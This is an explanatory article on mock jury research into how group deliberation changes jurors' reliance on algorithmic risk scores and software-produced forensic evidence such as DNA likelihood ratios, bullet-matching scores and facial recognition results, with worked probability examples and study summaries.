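# Mock Jury Deliberation over Algorithmic Risk Scores and AI-Generated Forensic Evidence

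## Mock juries and the machine-made evidence put before them

In a jury trial, a group of laypeople, often twelve, hears the evidence, discusses it in private and returns a verdict. Some of that evidence now comes from software. A DNA analyst may testify that a program linked the defendant to a mixed sample from a weapon, or a psychologist may report that a formula places the defendant in a high-risk group for future violence. Few jurors can check either result. In *Juries Judging Science*, Hans (2025) describes the paradox that jurors need the expert because they lack the expert's knowledge, yet must judge whether the testimony is sound. Jurors can discuss the testimony before they decide, so psychologists and legal scholars ask whether this deliberation makes them more careful with a machine's output or more trusting of it.

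### How a mock trial experiment works

Researchers can rarely watch real jurors deliberate. A University of Chicago project audiotaped several federal juries in 1955, and the strong protest that followed led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001, *Jury Decision Making*). Ross (2024), in *Mock juries, real trials*, still considers live criminal deliberation all but impossible to study. Researchers usually simulate trials instead. A mock juror is a research participant who judges a simulated case alone, and a mock jury is a group of mock jurors who discuss the case and try to agree on a verdict.

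*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) recorded mock jurors' verdicts before and after deliberation, though the trial included no machine-made evidence. The 192 undergraduates formed 32 juries of six and listened to an audio trial in which a worker blamed his colon cancer on chemicals at his workplace. Two experts disagreed about the chemicals, one relying on a sound study of rats and the other on a study with no control group and no peer review. Half the participants heard lawyers attack the experts only over matters such as credentials and fees, while the other half also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker study. Because participants were assigned to the two versions at random, the researchers could attribute a reliable difference between the halves to the cross-examination. Each participant privately marked a verdict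 and a level of confidence. The six then talked until they agreed or half an hour had passed (a fifth of the juries ran out of time), and each person privately marked a second verdict.

In *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, Cohen and Berryessa (2026) ran seven mock juries over Zoom, each including a confederate instructed to dissent if everyone else agreed. All six participants who first voted not guilty switched to guilty in the second vote. Cohen and Berryessa caution that a switch alone cannot show whether a juror reconsidered the evidence or gave in to the group. People who spend half an hour rethinking a case by themselves may also change their minds. Comparing juries with individuals who had the same time alone would separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of more time to think.

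To learn about machine-made evidence in particular, an experimenter also has to vary the machine's output. Suppose that 40% of lone mock jurors convict without a software result and 60% convict with it, an effect of 20 percentage points. If juries convict 40% of the time without the result and 50% with it, deliberation has halved the effect. If they instead convict 75% of the time with it, deliberation has increased the effect. This design needs four groups of participants, two of them made up of whole juries, and few researchers have had the means to fill all four.

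Many experiments end after jurors vote privately, without any deliberation. *The Lay of the Empirical Land*, the opening chapter of a book on jury research, reports an early count of 72 mock-juror studies, of which 52% included deliberation. Holmes (2024) reviewed 21 experiments on how jurors treat evidence of a defendant's mental health condition, and most examined individual decisions.

The main reason is that each jury produces only one outcome, however many people sit on it. The 192 people whom Salerno and her co-authors recruited supplied 192 first votes but only 32 jury outcomes. If 8 of 16 juries convict in one condition and 12 of 16 in another, the gap between 50% and 75% could easily arise by chance. The same gap between two groups of 96 people who each decided alone would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Devine and colleagues found that many studies with deliberating groups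 reported no jury-level analysis, typically because they had too few juries or too little variation among the verdicts. Deliberation also makes scheduling harder. *Juror characteristics on trial* used nine sessions in a mock courtroom, and each could start only when all twelve participants had arrived.

Experimenters take other shortcuts too. In *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, Bornstein (1999) classified 113 simulations from one leading journal and found that 65% used students as jurors and 55% presented the trial in writing. These shortcuts may matter less than one would expect, since only five of 26 studies that compared students with other adults found an overall difference in their verdicts. Bornstein left open whether omitting deliberation matters. The Scottish Government calls studies without it "self-evidently less realistic" and adds that even studies with it sometimes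 allow very little time. Half an hour was typical in the studies that Devine's team reviewed.

### Algorithmic risk scores

An algorithmic risk score is a number or category, computed from a person's record and traits, that estimates the chance of future offending. Static-99R, for example, is a points table that evaluators use for adult men with a history of sexual offences. Its ten items include the man's age at release, his earlier sexual offences, whether any victim was a stranger and whether he has ever lived with a partner for two years. Earlier sexual offences can add up to three points, and release at 60 or older subtracts three. The total ranges from −3 to 12.

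To turn that total into a probability, the evaluator looks it up in the developers' table. The developers followed groups of released men over several years and estimated, for each score, the share who returned to court for another sexual offence. If the table gives 20% over five years, about 20 of every 100 men with that score in the follow-up group reoffended, but the score does not show whether the man in court is more like the 20 or the 80. The rate for a given score also depends on the follow-up group, and is higher among men whom officials had already singled out as dangerous.

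COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that combines a person's criminal record with answers to a long questionnaire, using a formula its maker keeps secret. It ranks the person's risk from 1 to 10 against a comparison group. A score of 8 places the person in the eighth tenth of that group, counting from the lowest risk; it does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

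Most risk scores go to judges, who see them at bail hearings and sentencing. American juries see them mainly in two settings. In some capital cases, notably in Texas, jurors must decide whether the defendant is likely to commit further violence before they can impose a death sentence. In sexually violent predator proceedings, the state asks to confine a person in a secure facility after the prison term ends, and several states let a jury decide. The evidence in these proceedings regularly includes Static-99R scores. In both settings, experts may base their testimony on a statistical formula (actuarial testimony) or on their own experience and judgment (clinical testimony). Juries hardly ever see COMPAS scores, so when researchers ask groups of laypeople to work with COMPAS predictions, the task is closer to a judge's than a juror's.

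### Machine-made forensic analyses

A machine-made forensic analysis is a comparison or identification produced largely by software. The type with the longest courtroom record is probabilistic genotyping, which interprets DNA samples that mix material from several people. These samples are hard to read by eye because contributors share genetic markers, parts of a person's profile can drop out, and the laboratory's copying process leaves small false signals. The software tests many possible combinations of profiles, far more than anyone could by hand, and assesses how well each would explain the signals in the sample. Sallavaci, in *Algorithms on Trial* (2025), points out that the analyst still chooses the number of contributors and the two propositions that the program compares, for instance that the suspect and one unknown person left the DNA, or that two unknown people did. Pullen-Blasnik,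 Eyal and Weissenbach (2023), in *‘Is your accuser me, or is it the software?’*, interviewed analysts at a large laboratory and studied admissibility hearings. The analysts sometimes described the program as merely a tool and sometimes as indispensable statistical support for their opinion. A juror who hears such a witness may find it hard to tell how much of the conclusion is the analyst's own.

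Bullet comparison algorithms address a different weakness, firearms examiners' reliance on subjective visual judgment. Rifling inside a gun barrel leaves scratches on certain bands of the bullet, known as lands. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) describes an algorithm that takes a cross-section from a 3D scan of each land, trims its edges and smooths it into a profile called a signature. A random forest, a machine-learning method that pools many decision trees, then compares pairs of signatures and gives each pair a score from 0 (different guns) to 1 (same gun). The bullets' overall score is an average across the lands that line up best. In the testimony that Rogers and Vanderplas wrote for their mock jurors, a score of 0.989 supported an identification, 0.34 was inconclusive and 0.034 pointed to different guns. The score measures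 similarity, so 0.989 does not by itself mean a 98.9% probability that one gun fired both bullets.

Facial recognition software searches a large database for faces that resemble a perpetrator caught on camera. It returns a list of candidates, often with a confidence score for each, and a human examiner decides which of them, if any, is the perpetrator. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), even professional facial examiners have averaged error rates of around 30% on simulated searches, which used clearer pictures than surveillance cameras usually supply. Police commonly treat the result as a lead, so jurors may hear only about the evidence it produced, such as an eyewitness picking the suspect from a set of photographs.

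### What a likelihood ratio does and does not tell a jury

Genotyping software reports its result as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the findings are if the suspect is the source than if someone else is. Turning this into the probability that the suspect is the source takes one more ingredient, the odds before the DNA result came in. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

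If, on the other evidence, any of 100,001 people in a city could equally well have left the sample, the prior odds that the suspect left it are 1 to 100,000. Multiplying by a laboratory's likelihood ratio of 10,000 gives posterior odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If a witness and a phone record had already brought the prior odds to 1 to 10, the same ratio would give posterior odds of 1,000 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

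People commit the prosecutor's fallacy when they hear "10,000 times more probable" and conclude that the odds of guilt are 10,000 to 1. In a simpler example from Hans, jurors who are told that 1% of people would match a crime-scene sample tend to infer a 99% chance of guilt. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the match because other people in the city would match too. In the first case above, the DNA result reduced the number of candidates, including the suspect, from 100,001 to about eleven, which is very informative but far short of proof.

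Being the source of the DNA also does not make someone guilty, since DNA transfers easily from person to object. Analysts at the laboratory that Pullen-Blasnik and colleagues studied do not testify about how or why the DNA got where it was found. They have also stopped using the word "match", partly because it invited the prosecutor's fallacy. Some critics argue that likelihood ratios usurp the jury's role and conflict with the presumption of innocence. Sallavaci replies that these critics misunderstand what an expert's opinion covers. The arithmetic supports that reply, because the jury still supplies the prior odds that the ratio multiplies, and so reaches the conclusion itself. Whether jurors do anything like this multiplication is an empirical question.

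### Which systems have reached juries

These tools work in quite different ways. An evaluator can complete Static-99R with a pencil. Probabilistic genotyping needs a computer, but it applies a statistical model that scientists wrote, and only some definitions of artificial intelligence are broad enough to include it. The bullet algorithm and modern facial recognition are machine learning in the ordinary sense, because their developers trained them on large sets of examples. Generative systems, which produce new text, images or video, are the newest group.

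As of late 2026, juries routinely see only the older statistical tools. Facial recognition comes up at trial mostly because investigators used it. Rogers and Vanderplas presented their 2023 study as groundwork for the future use of bullet-comparison algorithms in court. Courts have seen much less AI-generated and AI-enhanced material, and are still working out rules for it. In 2024, the judge in *State v. Puloka*, a Washington murder case, refused to let jurors see a phone video that the defence had sharpened with AI software.

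### Deference, over-reliance and sensitivity

Deference means letting a machine's output settle or strongly shift one's judgment. It can be reasonable, since a juror who defers to a sound DNA analysis will usually be right. Over-reliance is the narrower fault of following a machine's output when it is wrong. The facial recognition experiment measured something close to over-reliance. Its 149 participants, acting as examiners, compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates. The experimenters had assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 at random, so any influence the scores had was unwarranted. On a seven-point scale of resemblance, participants gave the face with the top score an average of 4.21, against 3.58 for the middle score and 3.20 for the lowest.

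Sensitivity means giving more weight to strong evidence than to weak evidence, rather than trusting all of it more or less. A jury that discounts every software result equally would avoid relying on some bad analyses, but it would also give too little weight to good ones, including those that clear a defendant. An experiment that only adds or removes a risk score can measure how much jurors defer to the score, but measuring sensitivity requires varying the quality of the evidence.

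Two studies of human experts show the difference between general scepticism and telling strong evidence from weak. In work by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera that Hans reviews, hearing an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of the first expert even when that expert's evidence was good. Salerno and colleagues found that participants who had heard the weaker study's flaws exposed distinguished better between the experts after deliberating. On a six-point credibility scale, they rated the strong expert 4.52 and the weak one 4.45 before deliberation, and 5.07 and 3.52 afterwards.

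## How group discussion can shrink or enlarge a shared error

Deliberation helped the mock jurors in the experiment by Salerno and her co-authors to tell a sound study from a flawed one. In other experiments it has made a shared bias worse. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found fewer than 30 studies that had measured the same bias in both individuals and groups. Groups amplified the bias more often than they reduced it, but no pattern predominated, and for seven of the 15 biases only one study made the comparison. Kerr and his co-authors concluded that neither groups nor individuals are generally more biased. Whether discussion shrinks or enlarges a bias depends most on how the group turns its members' first opinions into a decision, and also on how close the case is before anyone speaks.

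### From first votes to a verdict

Their theory uses social decision schemes, which the psychologist James Davis introduced in *Group decision and social interaction* in 1973. A social decision scheme is a rule that gives the probability of each group verdict from the members' first votes. Take a jury of r people who choose between guilty and not guilty. Anywhere from 0 to r of them may favour guilty at the start, and for each such number k the scheme gives the probability d(k) that the jury ends by convicting. If each juror independently votes guilty with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them do so is

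π(k) = [r! / (k! (r − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ʳ⁻ᵏ.

The jury's overall chance of convicting is the sum of π(k) × d(k) for k from 0 to r. The evidence affects individual jurors through p, and d(k) summarises everything that happens in the jury room.

Under a proportional scheme, d(k) equals k/r, so a jury in which nine of 12 members favor guilty convicts 75% of the time. Juries would then convict exactly as often as lone jurors. Kerr and colleagues knew of no group that behaves this way, but the scheme is a useful baseline.

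Majority schemes describe juries much better. In Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study of real trials, the majority on the first ballot got its verdict more than 90% of the time. Suppose that a jury of 12 convicts whenever seven or more members first vote guilty, and otherwise acquits. This rule describes the outcome of discussion; the formal verdict in an American criminal trial must usually be unanimous. If a software result raises each juror's chance of voting guilty by 10 percentage points, from 0.5 to 0.6, the jury's chance of convicting rises by about 28 points, from 0.39 to 0.67.

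In a weak case, the same evidence might raise each juror's chance of voting guilty from 0.1 to 0.2. Seven guilty votes would still be very unlikely, so the jury's chance of convicting would rise only from almost 0 to 0.004. The 10-point effect also shrinks in a very strong case, where a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 for each juror raises the jury's chance of convicting from 0.98 to just under 1.

This is one source of group polarization, the tendency of groups to end up further in the direction their members already leaned. It can happen without any juror becoming more extreme. Kerr and colleagues compare it to the 1992 American presidential election, in which a 6-point difference in the popular vote became a 37-point difference in the electoral college.

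The theory also suggests another explanation for the best-known evidence that deliberation removes bias. In 1978, Martin Kaplan and Lynn Miller showed mock jurors a re-enacted trial for attempted manslaughter in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberation, participants thought the defendant guiltier when the defence lawyer was the obnoxious one. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of 12, the difference was no longer reliable. Kaplan argued that jurors know they should ignore a lawyer's manners, so they discuss the evidence and the irrelevant impression fades. Kerr and colleagues point out that the evidence in the trial was either strong or weak, and that a majority scheme would remove the bias under those conditions anyway. Devine and colleagues later found a pattern consistent with this account in the wider literature. Pretrial publicity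 and similar influences affected juries most when the evidence was moderate, and little when it was weak or very strong.

Even if Kaplan was right about obnoxious lawyers, his explanation would apply poorly to machine-made evidence. Jurors are supposed to consider a DNA result that the judge has admitted, so nobody can end the discussion of it by pointing out that they aren't allowed to consider it.

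A strict seven-vote rule exaggerates what juries do. Devine and colleagues pooled first votes and outcomes from many studies, most of them with mock juries. Their figures for 1,662 six-person juries amount to an observed social decision scheme:

| First vote (guilty–not guilty) | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–0 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 5–1 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4–2 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
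| 3–3 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2–4 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1–5 | 1% | 92% | 7% |
| 0–6 | 0% | 98% | 2% |

With these percentages in the formula, discussion still enlarges the effect of evidence in a close case, though modestly, and shrinks it in a lopsided one. Evidence that raises each juror's probability of favoring conviction from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the conviction rate of six-person juries from 25.3% to 38.6%, so the 10-point effect grows to about 13 points rather than 28. An increase from 0.1 to 0.2 among jurors raises the juries' rate from 0.8% to 3.1%.

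### When one juror can persuade the rest

Suppose that the software result is flawed and that each of 12 jurors has an independent 10% chance of spotting the flaw. Under the scheme psychologists call "truth wins", any juror who spots it can always convince the others, so the jury misses it only when all 12 jurors do. The chance of that is 0.9^12, or about 0.28, so the jury finds the flaw about 72% of the time, compared with 10% for a lone juror.

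The advantage depends heavily on how easily that one juror can persuade the rest. If two jurors must see the problem before they can persuade the others, the jury's chance drops to 34%. If seven must see it, the chance is about 1 in 20,000, far lower than that of a single person deciding alone.

Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed four conditions under which a correct minority should win, and Kerr and colleagues build on them. Group members must share a way of judging answers, have enough information to reach the right answer, and be able to recognise it when they hear it. Whoever has that answer needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

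Arithmetic comes close to meeting these conditions. *Judicial error by groups and individuals* cites an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which groups of three made significantly fewer errors than individuals when updating probabilities about lotteries. Combining prior odds with a likelihood ratio is the same kind of task, so a juror who understands it could show the others, on paper, why a ratio of 10,000 need not mean near-certain guilt. But if a juror suspects that the analyst entered the wrong number of contributors into a genotyping program, the others cannot check the suspicion unless a witness has explained why that number matters and how it might be wrong.

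Groups can also be persuaded by a wrong answer. R. Scott Tindale, Susan Sheffey and Joseph Filkins gave four-person groups problems that invite the conjunction error, judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. When only one of the four members had made the error individually, 58% of the groups still made it. The prosecutor's fallacy is similarly intuitive and could spread through a jury in the same way.

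In an experiment on mitochondrial DNA that Hans describes, mock jurors with more reservations about science assessed the evidence less accurately. If such jurors lead the objections during deliberation, they may persuade a jury to reject a sound analysis as readily as a flawed one.

### Knowledge, conformity and the pull towards acquittal

A jury has more memory and experience to draw on than any one of its members. One juror may recall that the software expert conceded a limitation, and another may have worked in a laboratory. Devine and colleagues judged juries fairly effective at reviewing the facts of a case and catching members' factual mistakes, but poor at understanding the judge's instructions.

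Such knowledge helps only if someone mentions it, and groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In *Group decision making*, Collins describes an experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus in which groups chose among candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, the groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time. When the researchers split the information so that each member's share favored a worse candidate, the groups rarely chose the best one, even though they had all the necessary facts between them. In a trial, every juror hears the machine's output, but perhaps only one knows from experience how such a system goes wrong, so the jury is more likely to discuss the output than what that juror knows.

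Jurors may also follow the majority without being convinced. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans analysed questionnaires from jurors in 367 felony trials. In 38% of the trials, at least one juror said they would have reached a different verdict alone. A less conservative measure put the figure at 54%. Some of these jurors may have been reporting the view they held before deliberation persuaded them to change it.

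Experiments that Devine and colleagues review support both persuasion and conformity as explanations. Stasser and colleagues set up mock juries with a two-thirds majority and had two members of that majority argue for the other side. Changes of opinion followed the number of arguments for each verdict, not the number of people who had first favoured it, which suggests persuasion. Davis and colleagues varied the order of voting in evenly split juries. In an early poll, a juror who favoured acquittal and voted after three guilty votes was five times as likely to switch as one who voted at the same time as everyone else. That looks like conformity, since the order of voting adds no evidence about the crime. The distinction matters when software is flawed, because a good argument can change the mind of a juror who was persuaded, but a juror who is following the others may never hear or ask for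 one.

Jurors who favor acquittal also persuade others more easily than jurors who favor conviction. In a 1988 meta-analysis of 12 studies, Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found that initial two-thirds majorities for acquittal won 94% of the time, while those for conviction won 67%. Evenly split mock juries were about four times as likely to acquit as to convict. MacCoun and Kerr attribute this leniency asymmetry to the presumption of innocence and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under that standard, a juror arguing for acquittal only has to raise a doubt that the others cannot dismiss.

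It is less clear whether real juries share the asymmetry. Waters and Hans found no sign of it. Large first-vote majorities prevailed 89% of the time when they favoured conviction and 87% when they favoured acquittal. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argued that the way researchers had coded the field data would hide an asymmetry. After correcting for this in three field studies, they found one, though it was weaker than in mock juries. They suggest this is because the evidence in real trials is more one-sided than in the cases experimenters choose.

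When the asymmetry operates, it helps jurors who doubt a prosecution's software result. It would make it harder to correct an error in the defendant's favour, such as a DNA analysis that wrongly excludes the defendant as a source. It may not help such doubters at all when a capital jury considers a prediction of future violence. Early findings from the Capital Jury Project, a large interview study of former jurors in death penalty trials, suggested that juries without an initial consensus on the sentence tended towards death because undecided jurors more often settled on it.

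### One output heard by twelve people

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror has a better than even chance of being right and the jurors' votes are independent given the truth, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the claim that huge groups are infallible as controversial, and much of the later work concerns what happens under more realistic assumptions.

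Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, challenge the assumption that jurors err independently. Jurors all observe the same evidence rather than the crime itself, so if the evidence is misleading, it misleads them together. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, its chance of a correct majority verdict approaches, but cannot exceed, the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

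Suppose that a case depends on a software result that is wrong in 5% of trials, and that each juror votes as the result indicates 80% of the time. A lone juror is right in 77% of trials. As the jury grows, the accuracy of its majority vote approaches 95% but cannot exceed it. In the 5% of trials where the software is wrong, a larger jury is less likely to reach the correct verdict because its majority is more likely to follow the result.

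Shared evidence also weakens the earlier calculation that 12 jurors find a flaw 72% of the time, because that figure assumes each juror has a separate chance to notice it. Suppose instead that a skilled cross-examiner exposes the flaw to everyone in one trial out of ten, and nobody notices it in the other nine. Each juror still has a 10% chance of noticing the flaw, but the jury's chance is now also 10%. Jurors help one another to the extent that they bring different knowledge and doubts. Hans cites an experiment by Jason Schklar and Shari Diamond in which mock jurors did differ in relevant ways, and their prior beliefs about laboratory error and tampering affected how much weight they gave a DNA match.

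### What a study has to measure

In the four-group experiment that varies both deliberation and the machine's output, the quantity of interest is a difference of differences:

(J₁ − J₀) − (j₁ − j₀).

J₁ and J₀ are the shares of juries that convict with and without the evidence, and j₁ and j₀ are the same shares for individual jurors. For incriminating evidence, a negative result means that deliberation reduced the evidence's effect, and a positive result means that deliberation increased it.

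Deliberation can make juries more lenient without making them less biased, so a fall in convictions is not enough to show that it corrected an error. In a 1981 experiment by William Thompson, Geoffrey Fong and David Rosenhan, mock jurors heard inadmissible evidence that favoured either the prosecution or the defence. Of the jurors who heard the pro-prosecution evidence, 53% individually favoured conviction, but only 39% of their juries convicted. With the pro-defence evidence, the rate also fell, from 38% to 21%. The gap between the two conditions, which measures the influence of the evidence, was 15 points among jurors and 18 among juries, which is not a reliable change.

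A comparison of lone jurors with juries has to cover both sound and flawed evidence. For example, a sound software result and a flawed one might each add 20 percentage points to lone jurors' conviction rate. If each adds only 5 points among juries, deliberation has made people more sceptical of software in general. If the sound result still adds 20 points and the flawed one adds 5, deliberation has made them better at telling the two apart. An experiment needs six groups to distinguish these outcomes: lone jurors who receive a sound result, a flawed result or none, and juries who receive the same three.

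Suppose that lone jurors convict equally often whether the result is sound or flawed. Juries in the two conditions then start from the same range of first votes, so if they use the same social decision scheme, they must also convict equally often. A difference that appears only among juries means the flaw changed the discussion. The credibility ratings that Salerno and her co-authors collected resemble this case, since they were nearly equal before deliberation and well apart afterwards, although participants had also had longer to think, which could explain some of the change.

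Evidence can also change the discussion for the worse. *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation* (MacCoun, 1990) found that a defendant's looks affected mock jurors' judgments only after they had deliberated. Among four-person juries that began evenly split, all four juries with an attractive defendant acquitted, but only three of the ten with an unattractive defendant did. These numbers are too small to settle much, but they suggest that unattractive defendants got less of the usual benefit of the doubt. A machine's output could have a similar influence if jurors used it as a tiebreaker, as chat records show people doing in an experiment with a recidivism algorithm. In the earlier example, where each juror has a 0.6 chance of voting guilty and seven votes are needed to convict, the jury's chance of convicting would rise from 67% to 84% if the software settled every six–six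 split in favour of guilt. An experiment without deliberation would miss this effect because lone jurors have no ties to break.

Recording first votes as well as verdicts lets a researcher see whether evidence changed juries' first votes or how they moved from those votes to a verdict. Estimating the whole scheme, however, requires many participants. Kerr and colleagues calculate that comparing two conditions, with ten 12-person juries per condition for each of the 13 possible first-vote splits, would take at least 3,120 people.

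Smaller studies often analyse individual jurors' opinions after deliberation, which gives them more data points but creates a statistical trap. People who have just spent half an hour persuading one another are not independent observations. The intraclass correlation measures the problem as the share of the total variation in opinions that lies between juries rather than within them. For juries of m people,

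design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation.

With 480 jurors in juries of eight and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. Dividing 480 by 2.4 gives an effective sample size of 200. If the members of every jury agreed completely, the correlation would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 60, the number of juries.

Treating jurors who deliberated together as independent can make chance variation look like a real effect. Suppose that half of the 480 jurors heard a software result, and that after deliberation 55% of that half favour conviction, compared with 45% of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100 if all 480 jurors were independent, but about 16 times in 100 if the effective sample were 200.

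Analysing whole juries avoids this problem but leaves few data points, which can make deliberation appear to correct the error when it doesn't. An experimenter may find a statistically significant effect of flawed evidence among hundreds of lone jurors and no significant effect among 30 juries, even if the effect is equally large in both. The experimenter has to test the difference between the two effects directly, and Kerr and colleagues found that many of the studies they reviewed did not report this test.

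## How individual mock jurors weigh machine-made evidence

Deliberation can weaken or strengthen jurors' deference to machine-made evidence only if they defer to it in the first place. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from mock jurors who decide alone. A common worry is that jurors give a conclusion more weight merely because software produced it. Experimenters can test this by giving some mock jurors a human expert's conclusion and others the same conclusion from a machine.

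### A bullet-matching algorithm at trial

Rogers and Vanderplas ran such an experiment with their bullet-comparison testimony. They recruited American adults through Prolific, an online research platform, aiming for a sample that mirrored the country in age, race and gender. They analysed the answers of the 569 people who passed both attention checks. Participants read testimony from the trial of Richard Cole for an attempted robbery at a convenience store. The only evidence tying Cole to the scene was a firearms examiner's comparison of a bullet recovered there with test shots from a gun in Cole's car.

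The examiner concluded that the gun had fired the bullet, that it had not, or that the comparison was inconclusive. Some participants read only this testimony. Others also learned that an algorithm had scored the bullets, and a second witness, who had helped develop the algorithm, described its steps and limitations. The algorithm's result always matched the examiner's conclusion.

Rogers and Vanderplas also varied whether the transcript had pictures. The illustrated versions showed the rifling inside a barrel, a fired bullet, and scratch marks under a comparison microscope. Those with the algorithm also included a scan of a bullet's surface, plots of the signatures, and a grid of scores for every pairing of lands on the two bullets. Lands run in sequence around a bullet, so two bullets from the same gun produce a diagonal line of high scores in the grid. There were 12 versions of the trial,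 combining three conclusions with the presence or absence of the algorithm and of pictures, and participants were randomly assigned one each.

Verdicts depended heavily on the examiner's conclusion. Of the 182 participants who read that the bullets matched, 112 (62%) voted to convict. Only 13 of 191 (7%) did so after an inconclusive result, and 10 of 196 (5%) after the examiner ruled the gun out. Participants who saw the algorithm's match score gave much the same spread of estimates of the probability that Cole had committed the crime as those who did not, although Rogers and Vanderplas had worried that people would mistake the score for that probability.

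Participants also judged Cole's guilt separately from whether his gun was used. Those who acquitted him despite a match put the chance that his gun was used at 76% on average, and the chance that he committed the crime at 60%. This distinction is sensible because matching a bullet to a gun does not show who held the gun.

These results are weak evidence against the idea that algorithmic evidence dazzles jurors. Only 75 of the participants who read about a match also read about the algorithm. With groups this size, the difference between conviction rates with and without the algorithm has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. The algorithm never contradicted the examiner, so participants never had to choose between them. It was also never wrong, so the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

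### When almost everyone gives top marks

Rogers and Vanderplas also asked participants to rate the testimony on seven-point scales, but the ratings clustered near the top, which was a different problem. Of the 569 participants, 508 (89%) chose one of the top two points for the reliability of the examiner's comparison, and 535 did so for the examiner's credibility. Among the 259 who rated the credibility of the algorithm's developer, 250 did so.

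The ratings show scale compression, meaning that nearly all the answers fall at one end of the scale, whatever the experimenter changes. Rogers and Vanderplas compare it to an exam with a class average of 95, which cannot separate students who know the material extremely well from those who have only partly mastered it. A participant who already considers the examiner "extremely reliable" cannot give a higher rating when pictures or an algorithm make the testimony more convincing. The similar ratings across the 12 versions therefore do not rule out an effect of pictures or algorithms.

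The transcript gave participants little reason to doubt the examiner. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest adding a tougher cross-examination about error rates, examples of wrongful convictions based on firearms evidence, and judge's instructions on reasonable doubt. These additions would pull the average rating towards the middle of the scale, where it could move in either direction.

Participants rated their understanding of the examiner's visual comparison higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Among the 259 who read about both, 209 chose one of the top two levels of understanding for the visual comparison, and 159 did so for the algorithm. Many evidently trusted the developer's testimony without feeling they had fully followed it. Self-ratings are a poor measure of what people have learned, so actual understanding may have been lower.

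In a 2024 dissertation, *Measuring Jury Perception of Explainable Machine Learning and Demonstrative Evidence*, Rogers looked for ways around the ceiling effect. Rogers compared a rating of the strength of the evidence with a verdict, a yes-or-no opinion on guilt, a numerical probability of guilt, an estimate of the chances of guilt or innocence, and the amount a participant would bet on being right. A bet can reveal differences in confidence that the rating hides, because someone who readily picks the top of a rating scale may still hesitate to stake much money on the answer. Rogers also analysed the notes that participants took while reading, and highlighted phrases in the transcript according to how often they appeared in the notes, to see which parts of the testimony people thought worth recording.

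### Formulas and clinical experience in predictions of violence

Research on risk testimony began with nearly the opposite concern, that jurors would undervalue a formula. In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), a psychiatrist had told a Texas jury that there was a "100% chance" that the defendant, whom he had never interviewed, would remain a threat to society. The Supreme Court allowed such testimony, reasoning that the defence could call its own expert and jurors could then decide whom to believe.

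Statistical evidence is usually better in such cases. *Publics' Perceptions of Machine Learning Based Risk Assessments* (Fine, 2021) cites a meta-analysis of 67 studies in which mental health practitioners' judgments were 13% less accurate than actuarial methods overall, and 17% less accurate for violent or criminal behaviour. If the Court was right about jurors, actuarial testimony should carry at least as much weight with them as clinical testimony.

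Krauss and Sales (2001), in *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making*, found that expert predictions of violence raised mock jurors' ratings of a defendant's dangerousness, but raised them less when the prediction was based on an actuarial method than when it was based on the expert's clinical opinion. Cox (2014), in *Information Processing, Psychopathy, and Juror Decision Making in a Capital Murder Case*, explains that undergraduates read about a capital case and rated the defendant before and after receiving one of the two kinds of testimony.

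Krauss and Sales then had the defence challenge the expert's testimony. Some participants read a cross-examination that attacked only the expert's credibility, and others read one that attacked the substance of the testimony. For the rest, the defence called an opposing expert, who relied on either clinical opinion or an actuarial method. Clinical testimony kept its advantage after these challenges, and they found only limited evidence that one kind of challenge worked better than another.

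The participants did not seem to know that they were favouring the weaker method. They rated the two kinds of testimony as equally scientific and equally influential on their decisions. From those ratings alone, a researcher would have concluded that the basis of the expert's opinion made no difference.

### Intuitive and analytic thinking

Krauss, Lieberman and Olson (2004), in *The effects of rational and experiential information processing of expert testimony*, tried to explain this preference with Seymour Epstein's cognitive-experiential self-theory. According to the theory, people process information through a fast, effortless experiential system that relies on emotion and personal experience, and a slower rational system that evaluates evidence analytically and with deliberate effort. Both contribute to all behaviour, but circumstances and personal habit can give one more influence.

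Clinical testimony suits experiential thinking. An expert can draw on years of practice to describe the man in court, and jurors can picture him committing another crime. An actuarial estimate describes a group of people who share his score, and jurors need some effort to work out what that implies about him. Mock jurors who rely on first impressions should therefore give more weight to the clinician, while those who analyse the testimony should give more to the actuarial estimate.

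Krauss and colleagues directed 163 mock jurors into either a rational or an experiential mode of thinking and gave them the same case materials as in the earlier research. As the theory predicted, participants in the rational mode gave more weight to actuarial testimony when they judged dangerousness, and those in the experiential mode gave more weight to clinical testimony. Changing how people approached the case was evidently enough to reverse the preference that Krauss and Sales had found.

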